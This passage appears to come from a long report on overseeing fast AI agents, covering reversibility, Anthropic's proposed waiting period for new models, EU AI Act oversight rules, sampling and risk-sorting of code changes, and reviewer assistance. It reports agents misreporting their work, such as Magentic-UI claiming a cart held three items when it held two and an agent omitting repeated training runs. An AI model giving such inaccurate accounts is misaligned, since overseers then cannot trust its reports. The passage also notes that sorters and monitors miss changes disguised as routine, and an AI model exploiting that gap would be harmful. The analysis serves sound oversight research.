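A company can also lengthen the time before an action's harm becomes permanent. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, the overseer has a month to notice a wrong deletion instead of a second. She can check the agent's work afterwards without slowing it down, so reversible actions are the easiest to oversee.

Keeping old copies costs money, and delaying an action so that someone can cancel it loses some of the speed that made the agent useful. If the company holds a payment for a day, the supplier gets it a day late. Some actions can't be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files, unauthorised payments and leaked private data among the harms agents can cause. A backup restores the files and a bank may recover the money, but leaked data can't be made private again once a stranger has read it.

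Even a long recovery period may be too short if the AI system works faster than its overseer can review, because time spent waiting for review counts towards n. For the programmer with more than nine weeks of code waiting, a 30-day backup would expire long before she reached the last batch.

Changes also get harder to undo as other work comes to depend on them. If an agent makes 20 changes a day, each building on the one before, a fault found after three days has about 60 later changes depending on it. The faulty change is still just as easy to delete, but someone has to work out which of the later ones make sense without it. A faster agent therefore leaves people less time to find a fault while it is still easy to undo.

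### Slowing down, and who pays for it

When an action is irreversible and no automatic test can check whether it is right, the remaining option is Bainbridge's, which is to make the machine work at a rate and by methods that people can follow. The methods matter as much as the rate, because an operator who disagrees with the computer's decision but can't follow how it was reached can't find where his reasoning differs from the computer's, even with more time.

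If an AI system has to wait for a person to check its work before acting on it, it loses most of its extra speed. Suppose an overseer can check work ten times as fast as she could produce it, and the system can produce it a hundred times as fast as she could. If the system waits for her checks, it can work at only a tenth of its full speed.

A company with no rivals might accept the delay. But a competitor that doesn't wait can offer the same service sooner or more cheaply, and the careful company loses customers. The strength of this pressure depends partly on who suffers from mistakes. Knight Capital bore most of its own losses, so it had good reason to be careful, yet it wasn't. A company whose mistakes mainly hurt other people has less reason to slow down.

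A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this disadvantage. Under the US limit on cervical slides, for example, a laboratory that obeys the rule doesn't lose business to one that legally lets its staff work faster. But national laws don't bind foreign competitors, a problem that comes up throughout the current debate about slowing AI development.

### A waiting period for new models

AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that models may soon be able to build their successors without people intervening or even understanding how they do it. He thinks it would be dangerous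 for any company to let them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legal waiting period. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

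Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of the essay, adds that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and that its models did much of the search for security issues. Six weeks was evidently long enough to be useful, though the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were.

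A waiting period delays one particular harm, a flaw in a new model affecting the models it helps to build, but it does not increase testers' capacity to check models. Suppose a company finishes a significantly better model every 30 days and each one has to wait 60. Two models will always be waiting, and the same testers will divide their time between them. Each model gets 30 days of the team's work, the same as with a 30-day wait. A longer wait gives testers more working time per model only if it also makes new models arrive less often.

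Some faults take calendar time to appear, however many testers there are. A proposal from earlier in November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would bar a company from using a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would begin when the company filed a digital fingerprint of that version with an auditor. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as ones that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

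This would cover more than Amodei's waiting period, which applies only to research on making models more capable. Under his proposal, a company could use a new model for other internal work on the first day, and a flaw could do damage there before anyone found it.

### Is two or three months enough?

Several critics think Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants a longer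 one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock's estimate and the one it resembles both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

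The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's original proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison fits the timing condition well, because a driver in fog is safe only if she can stop within the distance she can see. If she can see almost nothing, slowing down a little may not help.

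Amodei and Lifland both want to go slower, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. With that lead, the United States could slow down alone for a few months and still be ahead, but not for many years, which is why Lifland wants to pause and try to negotiate an international agreement.

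Competition already seems to affect what companies will do alone. Anthropic adopted 14 days although it recommends 60 to 90, which The Straits Times attributes to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, because companies copy safety measures that help a rival recruit staff. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's success also spurs other companies to race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate.

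Others oppose a legal speed limit. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought companies could slow down by themselves, and would rather hold them liable for harm than make them seek approval. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, but it works less well if the harm would be greater than the company could pay for. Amodei wants both regulation and liability.

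Two weeks before Amodei's second essay, Leicht (2026) raised a more practical problem in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*: nobody had said what pacing would mean or how to enforce it. Deciding when a model is "significantly" more capable is harder than checking a number of days, which is easy, and a company in a hurry would have an interest in describing its improvements as small.

### What European law asks of overseers

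The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

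These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The requirements would usually not apply to a coding agent that a company uses to write ordinary software.

Article 14 requires that people be able to notice, understand and act, but it leaves out the timing condition's comparison with d, which is whether they can do so before the harm is irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the demands on them at each decision. A stop button like the one Article 14 describes would not have helped Knight's staff, because they wouldn't have known when to press it.

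A regulator could still read a time requirement into the word "effectively", because it would be hard to argue that a person effectively oversees a system that can do all its damage in a second. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and enough time might count as support.

In one case, Article 14 does require people to check a system's output before anyone acts on it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm each match, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring two checks halves the number of matches a team can handle, so a team that can make 300 careful checks an hour can confirm only 150 matches. The article sets no minimum time for a check, so if 200 matches arrive each hour, the team can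 either let a queue build up or rush the checks.

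## Choosing what to read when not everything can be read

A company that won't slow its agents down and can't hire enough people to read all their work has to leave some of it unread, but it can choose which part.

### What a random sample catches

The simplest choice is to pick items at random. Let f be the reviewer's coverage and s her hit rate. To catch a particular bad item, she must both pick it and spot the fault, which has probability fs. She misses all of k bad items with probability (1 − fs)^k, so her chance of catching at least one is

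1 − (1 − fs)^k

If she reads a tenth of the items and catches 80% of the bad ones she reads, fs is 0.08.

| Bad items (k) | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 81% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 98% | 4 |

Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated mistakes but likely to miss a serious mistake that happens only once. If an agent forgets to check users' permissions in 20 places, the reviewer will probably see at least one of them and can then search for the rest. If she doesn't search, she will miss about 18 of the 20. If the agent deletes the wrong database once, she has a 92% chance of missing it.

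The formula holds only if she chooses at random, which she doesn't if she reads the shortest changes first. It also assumes that each bad item gives her an independent chance to catch something. Suppose she always recognises four kinds of mistake out of five and never recognises the fifth. If the agent makes one kind of mistake twenty times, her chance of catching it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 70% instead of 81%, and more repetition can't raise it above 80%. If all twenty bad items are in one batch and she picks whole batches, her chance of seeing any of them falls to about 10%.

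### How auditors use samples

Financial auditors have used samples for decades, mainly to judge a whole set of records. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines audit sampling as testing only some of the items in a set to evaluate a characteristic of them all. An auditor might use it to test a control, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment. Long-standing PCAOB guidance bases the sample size on how often the auditor could tolerate breaches of the rule, how often she expects them, and how much risk she accepts of trusting the control too much.

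Suppose she could tolerate breaches in 5% of payments, expects none, and wants to be 95% confident. She needs a sample of 59 payments, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. If all 59 have proper approval, she can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 5%. Audit firms typically work at 90% to 95% confidence, and at 90% she would need only 45 payments. Stricter limits take much more reading. At 95% confidence, she would need 299 clean payments to rule out a breach rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%.

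These numbers barely depend on how many payments there are. If agents produced ten times as much work, a random sample of 59 would measure their error rate just as well, but the share of errors it stopped would fall by a factor of ten. A slow overseer can therefore keep measuring a fast system's error rate even when she can no longer catch most of its errors.

A low error rate can still mean a lot of errors. At Anthropic's rate of about 30,000 changes a day, a clean sample of 299 would be compatible with nearly 300 bad changes daily. Code reviewers also miss things more easily than an auditor looking for a signature. If they catch 80% of the bad items they read, they need 74 clean items instead of 59 to rule out an error rate of 5%. Any sample can also mislead by chance, and the PCAOB warns auditors that a sample may make a control look more or less effective than it is.

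### Sorting by risk

Auditors usually examine the largest transactions individually and sample the rest. A software company can do something similar if it can tell which changes are most likely to cause harm.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes people need to read. Fixed rules first send certain changes to people, including any that touch code covered by financial-reporting law. For routine jobs that Meta gives its coding agent, RADAR also requires that the job has gone 60 days without causing an incident. A statistical model then scores the risk of each change, and an AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. If an agent's change passes every step, it can be merged without a person reading it. The paper reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes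 and merged 331,720 of them.

Good sorting helps reviewers catch many more bad changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that would cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are bad, and people can read 1,000 changes and catch 80% of the bad ones they read. They would see about 10 bad changes and catch 8 if they chose at random, but would see 60 and catch 48 if they read the flagged changes.

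Sorting also makes the unread changes safer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general relation:

error rate among unread items = p(1 − R)/(1 − b)

Here p is the overall error rate, b is the share of items people read, and R is the share of all errors that fall among those items. In the example, the error rate among unread changes is 1% × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44%, compared with 1% if people chose which changes to read at random.

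At Meta, changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them one-third as often. But RADAR takes changes that look safe, which would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment was not random. The figures are good evidence that Meta can recognise safe changes, but much weaker evidence that automated review is as good as human review.

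Sorting fails when the worst items look ordinary. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a dangerous change may skip careful review if the sorter rates it as low-risk. Under random sampling, the reviewer in the earlier example had at least an 8% chance of catching such a change. A sorter that learns from past incidents may overlook a new kind of failure, and anyone trying to sneak a change past it will make that change look routine. Some failures never reach the sorter. Knight Capital's trouble began with code missing from one server, so a system that scores code changes would have had nothing to score.

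A monitor that selects actions for people to review also creates work by raising false alarms. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, people get one false alarm per hundred actions but 10,000 per million. As agents speed up, people have more flagged actions to review.

If output keeps growing, cutting the amount to review only delays the point at which it exceeds reviewers' capacity. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that with 30% annual growth and fixed capacity, a permanent 95% cut delays that point by 11.4 years. The number of changes Anthropic merged per day grew about twelvefold between May and September, and at that rate the same cut would delay it by about five months. Naito would instead limit how much patent offices, courts and journals accept for review at once.

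### Checking the pile marked safe

To measure how well a sorter works, people also have to read some of the items it didn't flag. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of those. The AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper, or as few as 13% of them (120 of 920) if the other 800 were all acceptable too. Reading a random 192 of the 800 would be enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within about 50, with 95% confidence.

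Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build such checks into the sorting. A person reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of those above it. If γ is 5%, each error that a random check finds stands for about twenty, nineteen of which nobody saw. The method raises or lowers the threshold accordingly, to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that

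|share escaping − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ)/n

where n is the expected number of errors and η sets how far the threshold moves each time.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless, although people would then have to review far more. But it depends on the random checks, because 1/γ grows without limit as γ approaches zero. It is also weak when errors are rare. With γ at 5%, the 1/γ term adds 2 percentage points to the margin after 1,000 errors, but 200 points after ten, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The proof also assumes that the human auditor never misses an error, which is hard to believe given the research on hurried and inattentive reviewers.

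Random checks may include very few of the cases the monitor is most likely to misclassify. Jarmak recommends sampling extra items from areas where the monitor is expected to do badly, then weighting the results to match the real mix of work.

These checks can also catch errors directly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

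### Approving plans, tests and batches

People can also review work at a higher level. Suppose an engineer spends twenty minutes approving a plan that an agent then carries out in fifty changes. She has one item to check instead of fifty, which reduces the arrival rate G without slowing the agent.

An overseer who reviews plans can still judge whether the work is worth doing. If a plan states how long the company will keep customer records, she can object before anyone writes the code, when a change is still easy to make. Users of Claude Code reject many of its plans.

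But an agent can carry out a sound plan badly. The plan may call for deleting records thirty days after an account closes, while the code counts from the day the account opened. Longer tasks leave more room for such mismatches. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where people check an agent's work only at certain points in a task, so the number of actions between checks grows with the length of the task.

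Tests can catch some of what plan review misses, if someone reviews the tests. At the startup that Manji describes, an engineer reviewing an agent's work found a test that had passed the automated checks but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own computer. Both of the startup's engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the change by itself added little.

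Approving a whole batch works best when every item comes from the same fixed procedure. Meta lets engineers give a single approval for certain automatic edits, such as replacing an old function with a new one throughout the code. These edits follow exact rules, so an engineer who has checked the rules has a good idea of what every edit will do. Meta doesn't allow this blanket approval when a language model writes the edits, because each one may come out differently. Checking a few of an AI agent's fifty changes therefore doesn't show what the rest do.

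### What developers read and what they skip

Studies from 2026 suggest that developers already combine these methods, mostly without calculating anything. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. When they review agents' code, 63% compare it with the requirements and 56% look at exactly which lines changed. Only 38% rely on automated tests, and 20% keep or audit a log of what the agent did.

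The missing logs matter because an agent can do harm without leaving a trace in the code, for example by reading a password file. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't bring the same care to permission prompts. About half of the developers said they carefully review most or all of the code agents write. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance.

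Developers also don't seem to save their attention for the most dangerous situations. Those who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Scrutiny did vary somewhat with risk, as 21% of developers often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% did so for requests to use the internet or outside services.

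Developers reported all of this about themselves. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 responses as careless, duplicated, possibly automated or otherwise unusable, and the remaining 203 aren't a representative sample.

Interviews give a better idea of how people decide what to skip. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They set limits for agents in advance, planned work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. Four rules of thumb shortened the reviews:

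- If the plan is good, the work probably follows it.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look will reveal most problems.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The first three can save time at a tolerable risk, depending on how good the tests are and how much damage a mistake could do. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is harder to defend, because the overseer checks least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The developer read all of the code but may have caught only a small share of any mistakes in it.

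These interviews took place in mid-2025, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check at a glance. Larger tasks make the choice of checkpoints more important. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted agents to check in at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Milestones are convenient times to review the work, but reviewing then may not make subtle bugs easier to see.

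### Who answers for the item nobody read?

Suppose an engineer approves a batch of 1,000 changes after reading 100, and one of the other 900 destroys a customer's records. The company can tell the customer its average error rate, but it can't explain why anyone thought that change was safe, because nobody had judged it. If people are accountable only for whole batches, a good average may also hide a single disastrous change.

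The person named as responsible may have had little power over the outcome. Naito borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they don't meaningfully control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Jarmak argues that naming an owner who can't reject or narrow the work assigns accountability without control.

But requiring a named person to approve every item can be worse, because it may produce misleading approvals. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes provided someone fixed a particular figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, so compulsory human review is hard to defend for most changes. Even if that is true of finding bugs, it doesn't settle who should answer for the bugs that remain.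 Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that whoever directs a piece of work and accepts the results should be accountable for all of it, however much of it an AI system did. Independent auditors would choose some pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain them without AI help. Development of any work they couldn't explain would stop until they could. If a team didn't understand a quarter of its projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those projects. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that has committed to such a rule, so its effects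 are uncertain, but they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more carefully.

Reid and colleagues would assign responsibility to roles before anything goes wrong, instead of searching afterwards for the one person who made the decisive choice. They would also set a maximum load for each reviewer. If the work exceeded that maximum, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

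This suggests a fair way to divide the blame for the destroyed records. The engineer should answer for the 100 changes she read, if she had enough time to read them properly. Whoever decided that people would read only one change in ten, and could have decided otherwise, should answer for the other 900, because the results were foreseeable. If 1% of changes are bad and nothing else stops them, about nine bad ones will go in unread. Changes that could do intolerable and irreversible damage should never have been in a pile that people only sample.

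## What machine assistance adds to a slow reader

Sampling and sorting change what a person reads, but not how fast she reads. A company can also give her a machine that helps her check the work. The four main kinds of help each leave her with different things to judge.

| Kind of help | What the machine does | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Marks the places most likely to matter, such as suspicious cells on a slide | Whether the marked places are bad, and whether anything outside them is |
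| Summarising | Describes the work in fewer words or in a diagram | Whether the work described is acceptable, and whether the description is accurate and complete |
| Criticising | Names a suspected flaw and gives a reason | Whether the flaw is real and serious, and whether there are others |
| Automatic checking | Accepts or rejects each item in the person's place | Whether the checker tests for the right thing, and how often it is wrong |

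An overseer can quickly check what a pointer, a summary or a critique includes, but finding out what it left out is slow. If a tool marks a cell on a slide, she can judge that cell in a second or two, but she has to read the rest of the slide to find out whether it is clean. These tools save time mostly by letting her skip that second check.

An automatic checker can save an overseer more time, because she judges the checker instead of each item. Some checkers, such as proof checkers, give certain results within their limits. Others make mistakes, like the classifier in Anthropic's experiment, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands.

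### Reading slides with a machine's help

Cervical screening again provides some of the best measurements. In a 2026 randomised trial, Xue and colleagues had four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read slides from 1,920 women. They read each slide once by microscope and once with help from a deep-learning system trained to detect abnormal cells, with four weeks between readings.

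With help, the readers caught 85.7% of the abnormal slides, compared with 71.3% without it (P < .001). They correctly passed about the same share of normal slides, 86.5% with help and 85.1% without. Their reading time fell from 175 to 31 seconds a slide.

The Indianapolis screeners seemed to lose accuracy when they sped up by about a third. With the system's help, these readers went more than five times as fast and missed half as many abnormal slides. A gain of that size would transform most review jobs, but the programmer with 47 batches waiting would still check only about one batch in nine.

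ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) lists some limitations of the trial. The trial used the consensus of senior cytopathologists as the correct answer, without tissue samples to confirm it. The readers knew when they had help and knew they were being studied. More experienced readers might also gain less from the help.

The system did well without any reader at all, catching 91.8% of abnormal slides and correctly passing 84.0% of normal ones. Suppose 100 slides in 1,000 are abnormal. These rates would then give the following results:

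| | Abnormal slides caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 71 | 134 |
| Reader with the system | 86 | 122 |
| System alone | 92 | 144 |

Adding a reader to the system prevents about 22 false alarms but leads to six more abnormal slides being missed. The readers must sometimes have overruled the system when it was right. On these numbers, a laboratory that cared only about missed cases would do better without the reader, especially since the system alone missed none of the more serious abnormalities. The reader is worth having if false alarms are expensive, or if the system might fail in a way the trial didn't include.

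It also matters when the reader sees the machine's findings. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared four ways of reading with 108 cytopathologists and 1,620 slides. Without help, the cytopathologists correctly identified 66.2% of abnormal slides and 72.5% of normal ones.

| Way of reading | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity | Median time per slide |
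|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | – | – | 200 seconds |
| Person reads first, then sees the machine's findings | 20.2% | 13.2% | 235 seconds |
| Person sees the machine's findings from the start | 17.3% | 10.8% | 53 seconds |
| Machine sorts the slides first | 16.7% | 22.3% | 130 seconds |

Reading each slide before seeing the machine's findings raised sensitivity (the share of abnormal slides caught) the most, but it cut the number of slides a person could read in a day by about 15%. Seeing the findings from the start nearly quadrupled that number, and the cytopathologists preferred it. For someone who already can't keep up, the slightly higher sensitivity from reading first is unlikely to be worth spending more than four times as long on each slide.

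Help with finding the right passage works for documents too. A court can issue a *default judgment* when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, and someone has to confirm that each judgment meets a list of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who used an assistant that cited the relevant evidence were 5.3 percentage points more accurate but not significantly more confident. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who inspected AI-written explanations with a visual tool found more of the faulty ones in a short, timed task than people with a plainer tool.

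### Critics and opponents

Leike and Christiano think a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. If so, a machine that names possible flaws should help a slow reader a lot. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the model learned to write similar descriptions. It caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

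A critic can also be an opponent in a debate, where two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Each system then has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose an answer, read a short debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

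The judges answered correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it (P = .028). Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer whether or not it was correct, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate improved the judges' accuracy modestly, from below the 50% expected from guessing to 57.6%. The evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker than the changes in the two groups' scores suggest. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, and with groups that small, the gap between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

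Confidence gave some indication of which judgments were right. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but nearly three quarters of all judgments fell below that threshold. An overseer could accept her confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, if that person had time.

AI critics can also read material that human reviewers usually skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code behind a paper and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI reviewers were better only at checking the code.

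But the overseer still has to read the machine's critiques. In a trial at a large AI conference, people valued AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained that the reviews were long, fussy and sometimes wrong about what was in the paper (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)). If a critic raises ten points about every item and each point takes two minutes to judge, a reviewer can get through only three items an hour, even if some of the points are very good.

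### What people miss in an agent's account of its work

Summaries have a less encouraging record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants oversaw Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and shows a trace, a running record of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

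In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participants and the agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Another participant, who ordered a pizza with two side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had added all three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

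Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist listed what the task required, whether the agent had done each part, and what it had assumed. People then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
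|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. Still, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they might have done it the same way. An agent can choose sensible steps and still make a mistake in one of them, and a flowchart doesn't show that mistake.

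For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement brought up the evidence for it. Twelve new people made 48 judgments with this display and 48 with the original, half of them about wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the original to 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the original display and none with the new one. The new display did help people catch wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

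They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with their average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With the new display, they were slightly more confident in these wrong answers than in the right answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised this confidence. The researchers had deliberately based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

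Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Many of them also redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. Few people would do this in ordinary work.

A display can't show an overseer what the agent left out of its account, such as the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment. Overseers can also miss an agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI mentioned the assumption and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

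A reader who suspects an omission needs the raw record, but often can't get it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### When help makes a wrong answer more convincing

An explanation can persuade people whether or not it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation even when the recommendation was wrong. Training can have a similar effect. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people approve of. The training made the model better at convincing people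 but no better at the tasks. People approved wrong answers more often after the training, by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems.

A single adviser can also hide the evidence against its case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

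People are less likely to be misled by a machine's errors when it doesn't recommend an answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people on choosing which legal provision a piece of online content broke. Some received a recommendation with an explanation. Others received "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI system was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about eleven times as high with evaluative help as with a recommendation and explanation. For example, if 30% of people given a recommendation and explanation had chosen correctly, about 82% of those given evaluative help would have.

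The kind of error mattered almost as much. People did far better when the system's answer was completely off topic than when it was nearly right. As AI systems improve, more of their remaining mistakes will probably be near misses, so overseers may find them harder to spot.

### Do automated checks replace reading?

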